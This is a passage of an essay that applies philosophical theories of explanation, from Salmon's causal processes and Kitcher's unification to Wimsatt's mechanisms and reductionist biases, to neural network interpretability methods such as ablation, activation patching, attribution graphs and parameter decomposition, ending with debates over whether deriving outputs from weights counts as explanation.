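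The theory correctly handles the early counterexamples about direction. Falling air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, but no causal process runs from the barometer to the storm. Light reaches the flagpole before the light passing beside it reaches the ground, so the processes run from the pole to its shadow.

Both definitions refer to what *would* have happened, which Salmon regretted because he had no analysis of such claims. They also wrongly count some shadows as causal processes. Philip Kitcher imagined a vehicle sliding across an ice rink on skis. Someone throws an object so that it lands on the edge of the vehicle's shadow and slides along at the same speed. The dent this makes in the shadow persists, so by Salmon's definition the shadow transmits a mark.

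In 1994 Salmon replaced marks with quantities that physics conserves, such as momentum and electric charge, and defined a causal process as one that carries such a quantity. Hitchcock showed that a shadow can pass this test too, if it moves across an evenly charged metal plate so that the area in shadow always contains the same amount of charge.

Hitchcock thought Salmon's account could survive these puzzles, but he raised a more serious objection, using a game of pool. A player puts blue chalk on her cue, strikes the cue ball, and sinks the eight ball. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and leaves a blue spot on it. The cue ball carries both to the eight ball, so both are marks transmitted by a causal process. Only the momentum is relevant to the eight ball going in, but Salmon's network doesn't distinguish it from the chalk. Restricting the account to conserved quantities doesn't solve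 the problem, because the cue ball also carries electric charge, which is just as irrelevant as the chalk.

The same goes for the man who took the pills, since he interacted with them. Salmon had criticised Hempel for admitting irrelevant factors, but his own theory now admitted them too. He kept statistical relevance as a first stage of explanation, but Hitchcock found its purpose there unclear. Hitchcock suggested that relevance might need both a physical connection and a difference in probability.

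His objection is especially serious for neural networks. A map of a network's causal processes is just its wiring diagram, in which nearly every unit has a path to the output. The existence of a path therefore explains almost nothing about why the network gave one output rather than another; for that, we need to know which activations made the difference.

### Kitcher's defence of derivation

Other philosophers thought that Salmon had given up on arguments too soon. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, points out that science textbooks are full of explanations that are derivations, or nearly so. Examples include the derivations of the 45-degree launch angle that sends a projectile furthest on flat ground, the frequencies of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum, and the proportions of traits in crossed peas. Some people, such as historians, explain things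 without being able to derive them, but a defender of derivation can say that they are giving part of the information in a longer argument.

For Kitcher the main task is to say which relations between premises and conclusion are genuinely relevant. He thinks an ideal explanation of a tower's height would derive it from the builder's plans, how well the builder carried them out, and the stability of the result. Mentioning the tower's shadow helps to explain the height only if the builder wanted a shadow of a certain length, because then it tells us about the plans.

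But why prefer the derivation from plans, when the derivation from the shadow is equally valid? Kitcher's general answer is unification, which means deriving as many facts as possible using as few patterns of argument as possible. Plans account for the heights of towers in sunlight and in the dark. The pattern that starts from shadows works only for things that cast them, and tells us nothing that we couldn't already derive. The pills fail in a similar way, since one argument about men covers those who take them and those who don't. (The same standard would favour an argument about a network that covers many inputs at once.)

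This is a good reply to the flagpole and pill examples, but a weak one to the paresis example. A defender of derivation can replace the question with a narrower one, such as why the mayor got paresis rather than a councillor who never had syphilis. We can deduce that the councillor didn't get it, but we still can't deduce that the mayor did.

A network with fixed weights has few cases like the mayor's, because its scores follow with certainty from the input. Such cases arise when software picks the next token at random. In the earlier example with two tokens at a temperature of 1, the software picks the lower-scoring token 27 per cent of the time. When it does, the weights explain why that token had a 27 per cent chance, but not why the software picked it. But the software usually computes its "random" number from a formula with a known starting value, and if we add the formula and that value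 to the premises, we can derive the choice.

The direction of explanation is also less of a problem than it was for the flagpole. The counting network's output is y = A − 2B, so we can deduce B from A and y. But the architecture specifies that the network computes y from B, so we can require each step of a derivation to follow the order of computation.

### Conditioning on a network's activations

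Irrelevant factors are a real problem for networks, and Salmon meant his model to remove them. We can try it on the counting network, with the four possible inputs equally common.

The output is 1 for two of the four inputs, so the prior probability of a 1 is 0.5. Unit B is 0 for three inputs, and two of those give an output of 1, so the probability of a 1 when B is 0 is 0.67. When B is 1, the output is never 1, so B looks relevant. But the output is 1 exactly when A is 1, so once we know A, learning B changes nothing. A screens off B, and by Salmon's rule we leave B out of the explanation.

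This is a mistake, because without B the network gives the wrong answer when both inputs are on. We couldn't have found this by watching the network in normal use, because A is then 2 only when B is 1.

The problem is worse in larger networks. The input fixes everything that happens inside, so knowing the whole input screens off every activation from the output. A complete list of the activations in one layer usually fixes the output too, so it screens off the input. (Wimsatt revised screening off to weigh the gain from a more detailed description against the effort it takes.) We can't use statistics alone to choose between these descriptions or to identify the parts that produce the output. Salmon's solution to the same difficulty in the case of the cancelled play was to interfere.

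### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers interfere with networks in two main ways. In ablation, they replace a part's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on an unrelated input. In activation patching, also called interchange intervention, they copy in the part's activation from a run on another chosen input. In both cases, they then measure how much the output changes.

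Ablation asks whether the output depends on the information that the part normally supplies. The answer can depend on the replacement value. B's average over the four inputs is 0.25, and these are the results of two ablations:

| Inputs on | Normal output | Output with B at 0 | Output with B at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

If we count any output above 0.5 as "yes", the network gets one of the four inputs wrong when we set B to zero and three wrong when we set B to its average, so B seems more important in the second test. But if we measure the average squared error instead, it is 1 in the first test and 0.75 in the second, so B seems less important in the second test. Neither test is wrong, because how much B matters is undefined until we say what we are comparing with and how we measure the damage.

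According to Kitcher, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen held that every why-question contains a contrast. When a priest asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed anything. Patching makes the contrast explicit by using a second input to supply it.

For example, we can ask why the counting network outputs 1 with one input on, rather than 0 as it does with both on. Start with one input on, so that A is 1 and B is 0, and copy in values from the run with both on, where A is 2 and B is 1:

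- Copying only A gives 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.
- Copying only B gives 1 − 2 × 1 = −1.
- Copying both gives 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

Each unit affects the output, but we have to change both to get the 0 we were asking about. B is also relevant when one input is on. Setting it to 1 then changes the output a great deal, and setting it to 0 has no effect only because it is already 0.

Both methods compare what happens with and without a factor, as Salmon did. If we average the results over many inputs, we can state them as two probabilities of a correct output. The main difference is that Salmon's groups contain only cases that occur, while an intervention can create cases that would never occur otherwise, such as A at 2 with B at 0. Creating such cases lets interventions avoid the mistake about B, but it is also a risk, because a network may behave oddly with activations unlike those that occurred in training.

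Salmon also wanted an explanation to include *all* the relevant factors, but researchers often test parts one at a time, which can miss some of them. A part can look useless only because another part makes up for its loss, as happened with the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

### Can anyone change attention surgically?

Attention shares were a popular target for such experiments because they seemed to show which words a model was relying on. Two studies from 2019 cast doubt on this. Jain and Wallace scrambled the shares in trained models, and in some cases the models did just as well. They also searched for shares that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output unchanged. Serrano and Smith set shares to zero, in some cases more than 90 per cent of them, without affecting performance. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that some of the tasks were too easy to need attention,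 and that altering only the shares makes little sense because training had fitted the rest of the model to the original ones.

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) apply the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation to attention. On this account, an explanation has to show how the outcome would differ if the factors had been different, and we find this out through surgical interventions, which change one factor while holding other causes fixed. Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can intervene on attention this way, because attention shares come from a long series of earlier calculations that are all part of the relevant system. They conclude that attention shares can't provide causal explanations of a model's output, and recommend non-causal kinds of explanation instead, including mathematical ones.

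The argument seems too strong. To intervene surgically on a factor, we cut it off from its usual causes, and software can do that to attention by setting the shares to any values while leaving every earlier activation unchanged. We can also intervene on a factor that affects the outcome only through other variables. Grimsley and colleagues say such an intervention fails because we can't hold those variables fixed and still see an effect, but we shouldn't hold them fixed. For example, we can find out what a light switch does by flipping it, even though it works only through the current in the wire.

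A narrower version of their conclusion still holds. Since the shares always add up to 1, we can't change one on its own. If we set one to zero, we either leave a total below 1, which the head never produces, or scale up the others, so either way we change more than one thing. We can still intervene on all the shares together, or on the scores that produce them, as long as we say so.

Attention to a position also differs from attention to the word at that position. By the later layers, the activations at one position usually contain information from many other positions. So even changing an attention share without side effects may not show which words the model relied on.

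The studies found that large changes to the shares often made no difference to the output. By Woodward's own standard, this suggests that the exact shares were not relevant to those outputs, though it doesn't show that attention is never relevant.

### What a relevance result leaves underived

Suppose an experimenter has tested the counting network thoroughly without seeing its weights. They have recorded A, B and the output for all four inputs, and tried every ablation and every patch. They know that both units matter, and for which inputs. They can probably work out that the output is A − 2B.

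The experimenters still can't derive what B does with inputs they haven't tested. Unit B is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but the experiments would have given the same results if it had been x₁ × x₂, because both formulas give 1 when both inputs are on and 0 when either is off. When both inputs are 0.5, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 0.25, so the network would output 1 with the first and 0.5 with the second. Someone with the weights can calculate this output, but the experimenters have to guess which formula is right or test that input too.

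Likewise, if we find that a head in a language model matters on 1,000 sentences, we can extend the finding to other sentences only by assuming that they are similar. The finding also doesn't show what the head computes, or why changing it moves the output by the amount it does.

The weights fill these gaps, but they don't replace the experiments. A derivation of one output from all the weights includes every unit, whether or not it affected the output much. Salmon used the pills to show that a valid argument can contain an irrelevant premise. In a network with billions of weights, many may have almost no effect on a given output, and we need some test of relevance to find out which.

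## Locating the mechanism, as Wimsatt proposed

Experiments can show that certain parts of a system matter without showing how those parts work together. Wimsatt thought a reductive explanation has to explain how they work together by finding the mechanism, meaning the parts whose organised interactions produce the behaviour. He thought philosophers had missed this because they used the word "reduction" for two different activities.

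### Old theories and lower levels

Wimsatt opened his 1976 paper by asking, among other things, whether reduction is about one theory succeeding another, explanation, or both. In 2006, building on work by Thomas Nickles, he answered that there are two kinds of reduction. Successional reduction relates a theory to the one that replaced it, and inter-level explanation relates a whole to its parts.

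His example of the first kind is special relativity and Newton's mechanics. In Newton's mechanics the momentum of a body is mv, and in special relativity it is mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, Earth's orbital speed, the two formulas differ by five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light they differ by 15 per cent. So physicists can keep using the old theory for planets, count its successes as evidence for the new one, and test fast particles for differences.

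Scientists may drop something from an old theory if nothing in the new theory corresponds to it even roughly. Chemists dropped phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off, for this reason. Successional reduction therefore eliminates things only when it fails. Wimsatt holds that inter-level explanation never eliminates anything. When physicists explain a gas by its molecules, the gas still has a pressure. If such an explanation fails, we need the higher-level description even more, because we have no other way to organise what we observe. Phlogiston is no exception, because chemists at the time described both phlogiston and oxygen as bulk substances, and explained oxygen by atoms only later.

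Wimsatt's claim that explaining something from below never eliminates it may be too strong. Biologists gave up on vital forces partly because they found mechanisms inside cells, which looks like an elimination from below. Wimsatt could reply that the vital force belonged to a rival theory of the whole organism, but if he can reclassify every awkward case this way, his claim is partly a matter of definition. It is still a useful corrective. Deriving a network's output from its weights gives us no reason to say that features and circuits don't exist, though a better account of the same network in terms of other features might.

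### When a coarser description is enough

Salmon's rule was to drop any factor that another factor screens off. When the factors are at different levels, this rule always favours the lower level. If we knew the state of every molecule in a gas, we would learn nothing more from its temperature, but if we knew only the temperature, we would learn a little more from the molecules. The molecules screen off the temperature, so by Salmon's rule an ideal explanation would leave temperature out.

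Wimsatt's alternative is effective screening off, in which a higher-level description screens off a lower-level one if the extra detail would improve our predictions too little to be worth the effort. For example, the energy of a mole of helium kept at a fixed temperature typically fluctuates by about one part in a trillion. To predict those fluctuations we would have to follow 6 × 10²³ atoms.

The same thing happens in the network with 20 inputs whose output depends only on how many are on. Suppose training has left small errors in its weights, so that with one input on, the output is between 0.95 and 1.05 depending on which input it is. The full input then screens off the number of inputs that are on, in Salmon's sense, because it gives the exact output. But if we only want to know whether the output is above 0.5, the number of inputs that are on is enough, and it leaves far fewer cases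 to check. If we want the output to two decimal places, we need the full input.

Salmon's relation depends only on the probabilities, while Wimsatt's also depends on what we want to know and how much effort it takes to find out. This matters for networks because a computer can easily read and multiply billions of weights, but people can't follow the result. A description in terms of features may therefore be very useful to a person even if a program that checks a proof has no use for it.

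Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, also gives a less subjective reason to keep higher levels. He argues that things mostly interact with other things at their own level of organisation, so we can describe their behaviour most simply in that level's terms. A dust particle and a bacterium are made of very different things, but water jostles both in the same way because they are about the same size and mass. Whether features form a level like this is an empirical question. They would if a few simple rules described how features affect one another without referring back to the neurons.

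### The chromosome case

In the 1860s Gregor Mendel explained how pea plants inherit traits by supposing that each plant has pairs of hereditary "factors". In 1902 and 1903 Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed that these factors are located on chromosomes, the thread-like bodies that biologists could see in dividing cells. Wimsatt uses a list of ten matches between factors and chromosomes, which Lindley Darden compiled for her 1974 dissertation. In simplified form and a slightly different order, they are:

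| Chromosomes | Factors | Status when the hypothesis was made |
|---|---|---|
| Stay distinct | Stay distinct | Known |
| Come in pairs | Come in pairs | Known |
| Half go into each egg or sperm | Half go into each egg or sperm | Known |
| Pairs sort independently | Pairs sort independently | Prediction about chromosomes |
| Combine in the ratio 1:2:1 | Combine in the ratio 1:2:1 | Prediction about chromosomes |
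| Members of a pair can differ | One factor can be dominant and the other recessive | Prediction about chromosomes |
| Are paired in pure-bred organisms too | Are paired in pure-bred organisms too | Prediction about factors |
| Are fewer than the traits | Some are inherited together | Prediction about factors |
| Can be abnormal | Traits show matching abnormalities | Prediction about both |
| Can exchange segments | Factors inherited together sometimes separate | Prediction about both |

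Only the first three could have been evidence for the hypothesis at the start. Some of the others were impossible to check because the two chromosomes of a pair looked alike under the microscope. By 1931 Barbara McClintock, working on maize, and Curt Stern, working on fruit flies, had chromosomes with visible markers that let them tell the two apart. Wimsatt counted another 43 predictions that geneticists had drawn from the hypothesis by the early 1920s.

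Wimsatt tells this story to answer Jaegwon Kim, who was concerned with whether mental states are brain states. Kim argued in 1966 that observed correspondences are the only evidence we can have that two things are identical. The same correspondences would fit a theory on which the two things are distinct but always go together, so Kim thought we could prefer identity only for its simplicity. On this view, scientists should collect many correspondences before they conclude that two things are identical. But Boveri and Sutton proposed a location after finding three correspondences, and used that proposal to find the rest.

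Chromosomes are physical objects that can break and exchange pieces, so if factors are located on chromosomes, we should expect factors that usually travel together to separate occasionally. We would have no reason to expect this if factors and chromosomes were merely correlated. Kim could reply that someone who believed only in correspondences might have guessed that the matches would continue, but that belief would not have told them which matches to expect.

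### Deriving matches from a mechanism

Wimsatt concludes that we can derive correspondences from a mechanism but not the mechanism from a list of correspondences. Gene mapping, which grew out of the chromosome hypothesis, illustrates this.

Suppose that genes A and B, which started out on the same chromosome, end up separated in 5 per cent of offspring, and B and C in 8 per cent. These figures alone tell us nothing about A and C. Now add the premises that the genes lie in a line and that they separate when the chromosome exchanges segments somewhere between them. If B is in the middle, A and C end up separated when there is an exchange in one gap but not in the other. (For simplicity, ignore multiple exchanges within a gap.) If exchanges in the two gaps are independent, the probability is

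0.05 × 0.92 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.122

If A is in the middle instead, a similar calculation gives 0.033. So A and C should separate in about 12 or 3 per cent of offspring, depending on the order, and a breeding experiment can show which order is right. The premise that exchanges are independent is slightly wrong, since one exchange makes another nearby less likely, but geneticists could study that effect too.

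This is a derivation, and locating the genes supplied its main premises. Someone who looks for mechanisms can therefore still use deduction. Wimsatt rejects the idea that the explanation consists of a finished set of laws with bridge principles attached.

We can also use a mechanism to work out which correspondences *not* to expect. In 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan, who led the fruit-fly research, had to warn that a gene's position on a chromosome has nothing to do with the position of the trait on the body. Wimsatt adds in a footnote that Morgan was wrong about some genes, because the order of the HOX genes along the chromosome matches the order of the body regions they affect. So we can be right about the mechanism of inheritance and still draw the wrong conclusions from it about development.

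The second half of Wimsatt's claim needs qualifying. Scientists do *infer* mechanisms from lists of matches, as Boveri and Sutton did, but several mechanisms usually fit any list, and the list alone isn't enough to determine which one is right. In an extreme case, Méloux and colleagues found 45,000 readings of one tiny network.

### How reductionist methods go wrong

To find a mechanism, researchers usually take a system apart, study the parts, and put the results back together. Wimsatt calls such methods heuristics. They save effort and often work, but they don't guarantee a correct answer. Their errors are systematic, so we can often predict where a method will fail.

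He traces most of these errors to one choice. Researchers divide the world into a system and its environment. They can't study everything, so they have to simplify something. Since they want to explain the system by its parts, they simplify the environment first and more severely. (Someone who began by treating the *system* as uniform would have no parts to study.) Of the 20 biases Wimsatt lists, these apply most directly to networks:

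| Bias | Wimsatt's context or example | A network counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying the environment before the system | Models that treat an organism's surroundings as constant | Testing one sentence template |
| Holding the environment fixed and then missing its effects | Experiments that vary only the system | Never changing the instructions before the prompt |
| Choosing unusually regular cases | Mendel selected 7 stable traits out of 22 | Studying only behaviours with tidy circuits |
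| Treating whatever goes wrong without a part as its function | Calling spark plugs "sputter suppressors" | Naming a head after the error its removal causes |
| Assuming that each part has one function | Overlooking haemoglobin's other roles because it carries oxygen | Labelling a neuron by its strongest activations |
| Ignoring damage done by the experiment | Marking wild animals may affect their survival | Setting activations to values that never occur |
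| Combining results from incompatible conditions | Studying species separately and then combining the results | Joining circuits found on different prompts |
| Choosing problems to suit a tool | Finding jobs for a favourite laboratory organism | Asking only what a feature-finding method can answer |

Kaiser (2012), in *An Ontic Account of Explanatory Reduction in Biology*, treats some of the same tendencies as part of what makes an explanation reductive. On her account, reductive explanations in biology work at a lower level, focus on factors inside the system, and describe parts in isolation, though only two of these features are necessary. If she is right, a biologist can't remove all of these biases and still have a reductive explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that, for some questions, it is more fruitful to study molecular causes together with higher-level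 features.

Wimsatt suggests redrawing the boundary of the system to see whether the result changes, and modelling the same process one level up and one level down. In a language model, redrawing the boundary could mean treating the earlier parts of a conversation as part of the system instead of as fixed background.

A heuristic can also replace the original question with an easier one. Before the twentieth century, the problem of heredity was to explain both how traits pass to offspring and how they develop. Morgan's group solved the first half by studying chromosomes but hardly addressed development. Wimsatt thinks such a substitution is acceptable as long as nobody presents the result as an answer to the original question.

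### Real parts and artefacts

Taking a system apart can also produce parts that weren't there before. Biologists using electron microscopes used to see small structures in bacteria, which they called mesosomes and took to be organs of the cell. Wimsatt reports that their size and number depended on how the samples were prepared. By the mid-1980s biologists largely knew how to produce or avoid them, and most now regard them as damage caused by preparation.

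Wimsatt tests whether something is real by its robustness, meaning whether we can detect it in several independent ways. If three methods are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong at once 0.1 per cent of the time. If their errors are not independent, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent. Two feature-finding programs trained on the same activations with the same objective may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. A successful intervention, or a calculation from the weights, is a better second check.

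Robust parts needn't obey exact laws. In *Evolution and the Metabolism of Error*, Wimsatt describes the generalisations that hold in biology and engineering as "sloppy, gappy", meaning that similar causes in similar circumstances produce similar effects often enough to be useful. The mechanism should help us understand the exceptions to these generalisations, because they are the ways it can break down.

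### A procedure for networks

For a neural network, the approach comes to five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, and say which inputs it covers.
2. Decompose the network into candidate parts.
3. Locate the behaviour in some of those parts, for example by ablation or patching.
4. Predict something that wasn't used to find the parts.
5. Recombine the parts, and check that together they produce the behaviour in the whole network.

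The chromosome hypothesis did very well at the fourth step. For neural networks, the second step is the hardest to start, since they have no equivalent of chromosomes visible under a microscope. Researchers have recently tried building the parts from activations, building them from weights, and training networks that are easier to divide into parts.

### Building parts from activations

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in March 2025, use features as the parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network, with 30 million features, to reproduce the output of Haiku's neurons while using only a few features at a time. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how strongly each active feature contributed to the others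 and to the next token.

In one prompt, the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for capitals led to "Austin". If so, replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did when they made this change in Haiku itself. The graph also had a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route wasn't the whole mechanism.

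Other results surprised them. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, they found features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", active before the second line began. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature produced a line that ended in "habit". In another case, a feature involved in adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, such as 36 + 59, was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year. Nobody would have thought to look for a match between sums and citations without first locating the feature.

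The graphs don't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another, because they take the attention shares from the original run as given. The features also don't reproduce the neurons exactly, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference back in as an error term. If a neuron's output is 5 and the features give 4.2, for example, the graph includes an unexplained 0.8. This makes the total right by putting part of the answer into the premises. Without such corrections, a version of the method for a smaller model produced the same next token as the original only about half the time.

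Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in the successful cases the graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The published examples are therefore a selection, like Mendel's seven traits. The findings about Dallas and rhymes can still be correct, but we can't assume that the rest of the model works as tidily.

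### Building parts from weights

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at Apollo Research, introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They look for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible.

The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows what this means, if one layer combines the features and the next reads them off. We can split the weights into three components, each containing one feature's direction in both layers and zeros elsewhere. If only the first feature is on, the full network outputs 1, 0 and 0. The first component alone gives the same output, and so does the first component together with any fraction of the other two. We could also halve every weight to get two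 components that add up to the original weights, but every input would then need both.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. One represented five features in two dimensions, and another had to approximate 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. In both cases they expected roughly one component per feature or function, and largely found it. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, by then at Goodfire, made the method more stable. Their version sets the supposedly unnecessary components to random strengths during training and penalises any change in the output. It worked on somewhat larger toy networks. Christensen and Riggs then applied it to small transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025). In a transformer that repeats patterns from earlier in its input,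 they recovered the expected two-step circuit.

These predictions are weaker than those in the chromosome case. Finding a mechanism we already expected tests the method but tells us little new about the network. But components that add up to the weights leave no unexplained remainder, unlike an attribution graph, which has error terms, so they are more promising as premises for a derivation. We still need bridge principles to say what a component does in terms of words or cities, because the components don't come with labels. Toy networks with known features avoid that problem.

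### Training networks that come apart

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead of the method of analysis. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, so a behaviour had fewer ways to spread through the network.

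They chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a set level, replacing each removed part's activation with its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

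The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One early neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double from single. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit still does the task when the rest of the network is removed, and the network fails at the task when the circuit is removed.

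The most informative prediction came from another task, in which the network has to end a list with the right number of closing square brackets. Its circuit detects opening brackets and averages that signal over the preceding text to estimate how deeply the list is nested. The same number of brackets gives a smaller average in a longer text, so two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would close too few brackets in long lists, and it did. This is the kind of exception Wimsatt had in mind, a failure we can predict from the mechanism.

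Gao and colleagues describe some parts of the more complicated circuits only roughly, and their 20 tasks cover a tiny fraction of what the networks can do. Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers had not scaled past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret.

A more basic difficulty is that explaining how a sparse network closes quotation marks doesn't explain how an ordinary one does. The researchers have replaced the original question with an easier one, as happened with heredity. They know this, and trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse network and those of an ordinary one. In early experiments, changing a feature in the sparse network and translating the change sometimes had the intended effect on the ordinary network. This is some evidence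 that the two networks have something in common, but the translated change could produce the same effect through a different mechanism.

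## Judging whether a derivation from weights explains

Finding the mechanism behind a network's behaviour can take months, but anyone who has the weights can calculate the output for a given input. If that calculation counts as an explanation, we can already explain every output of every network. Philosophers have disagreed since 2020 about whether it does. Their usual example is a network that sorts mammograms by how dense the breast tissue is, because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. When a hospital tried the network, its classifications of tissue as dense or not dense matched those of experts 94 per cent of the time.

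### The argument that complexity doesn't matter

Engineers often assume that more accurate networks are harder to explain, because they tend to be more complex. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, deny this. Their argument has five steps:

1. An explanation has premises, something to be explained, and a connection between the two.
2. The standard accounts differ about the connection. Hempel's two models require a deduction from laws or an inference from statistical laws. Salmon requires causal processes and interactions. A later group, the "new mechanists", require parts whose activities produce the behaviour.
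3. None of these connections depends on how simple the premises are. If we replace one law with several that together entail it, for example, the conclusion still follows.
4. Networks fit all four accounts. For the deductive model, the premises are the weights, the architecture, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the image goes into the most probable category.
5. So even a very complex network is explainable.

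Erasmus and colleagues think that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, but that we can have an explanation without understanding it. For them, interpreting a network means turning one explanation into another that people understand better, for instance by approximating the network with a decision tree.

The third step is sound for deductions, but it sets a low standard. Erasmus and colleagues discuss someone who explains why salt dissolved and adds that the salt was hexed. They say the irrelevant addition makes the explanation worse, but it is still an explanation. By this standard, a calculation can explain an output even if most of its premises have almost no effect on that output. The conclusion that networks are explainable then means little more than that we can calculate what they do.

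### The objection from unification

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts that networks are explainable on all four accounts, but argues that they aren't on a fifth, Kitcher's unification account. This account also requires patterns of argument to be stringent, that is, to strictly limit what we can fill in. Newton's mechanics does very well on it because a few laws cover planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram network does badly because its outputs concern only breast tissue and Prasetya counts the information about every weight as a premise. A standard network of this design has about 11 million weights.

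This way of counting is open to question, because Kitcher counted patterns, and Newton's pattern stays the same however many planets' masses we fill in. We could likewise treat the weights as values to fill in to a single pattern of multiplying, adding up and applying a fixed function. This pattern covers a vast range of networks and inputs. But with suitable weights, a large enough network can approximate almost any function, so the pattern by itself rules out very little. Treating the weights as values therefore avoids counting millions of premises, but it leaves us with a pattern that isn't very stringent.

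The objection therefore applies to the bare calculation, but not to every derivation from weights. In the network whose 20 inputs mattered only through their sum, one line of algebra covered more than a million combinations of inputs. Prasetya allows for this, saying the verdict would change if a smaller set of principles could yield all the weights.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less. They think unification is a test of whole theories, not of single explanations. They also point out that AI research has its own unifying patterns. For example, researchers train many networks with the same method, and a network with the same design as the mammogram network can sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

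Their first reply concedes too much. Kitcher used unification to deny that deducing a flagpole's height from its shadow explains the height, because that deduction belongs to a less unifying set. If deductions from less unifying sets also explain, then the shadow does explain the flagpole's height. The two sides agree that "Are AI systems explainable?" is a bad question, and that we should ask in what sense they are explainable.

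### Laws, or facts about one network

In *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI"), Páez denies that even the original four accounts apply to neural networks. If an explanation is whatever produced the output, known or unknown, then every output trivially has one. But Páez thinks deep networks often have no explanation in the sense of a true description that somebody can give.

The best part of the objection concerns laws. Páez is right that neither of the two candidates Erasmus and colleagues offer is a law in Hempel's sense. The first is a description of the network's weights, which is a finite list of particular facts, and Hempel said that a statement equivalent to such a list isn't a law. The second is the rule that an image goes into the most probable category, which is a design decision that a programmer could reverse in one line of code.

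The calculation does have general premises, but they come from mathematics. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it never changes the output. This premise mentions no particular network, and we can use it to work out what would happen if we changed the weights, which we couldn't do with an accidental generalisation such as Salmon's about the apples in his refrigerator. But it is a theorem rather than a law of nature, so no experiment could refute it. A derivation from weights therefore has the same form as one of Hempel's explanations, with theorems in place of laws.

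The drawback of this substitution is that the theorems follow from the architecture and don't describe what training tends to produce. A law about that would let us predict a network's circuits before looking inside it. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability is still largely qualitative and has few simple governing laws. The paper proposes that a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics, could explain how mechanisms develop. *Evaluating Explanations* similarly gives work on circuits a low rating on its use of general laws, and compares cataloguing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

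Two of Páez's other objections are weaker. The first is that many different sets of weights can perform equally well, so nobody can verify which set produced an output. This is a problem for someone who has to infer the weights from a network's behaviour, but not for someone who has the file and can read them. The second is that even if we could see all the weights, we couldn't relate them to features of the input. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that in networks whose weights are mostly zero, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually. It finds that this is not true of ordinary networks, so the objection still has some force there.

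Páez would stop talking about explanation and ask whether people understand a system, judging by what they can do with it. One sign of understanding is correctly predicting what would happen if something were different. This is a sensible test of a person's understanding, but it doesn't show whether a given derivation is any good, because a well-informed user might predict a chatbot's answers without knowing anything about its weights.

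### From weights to behaviour, and back

Páez also thinks that causal descriptions of a network's calculation are analogies, because the process is mathematical. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, agrees that networks are abstract objects. Like other software, a network is a specification that many machines can carry out, and the causes are in the machines. But he argues that we can still intervene on a network. We can ask what the output would have been if an input or an activation had been different, and the usual rules for a clean intervention apply once we delete the word "cause" from them.

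A derivation from weights can still fail to explain if it runs from effect to cause. If the counting network's output is 1 and its first input is on, we can deduce from the weights that its second input is off. But the output doesn't explain the input, just as the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height.

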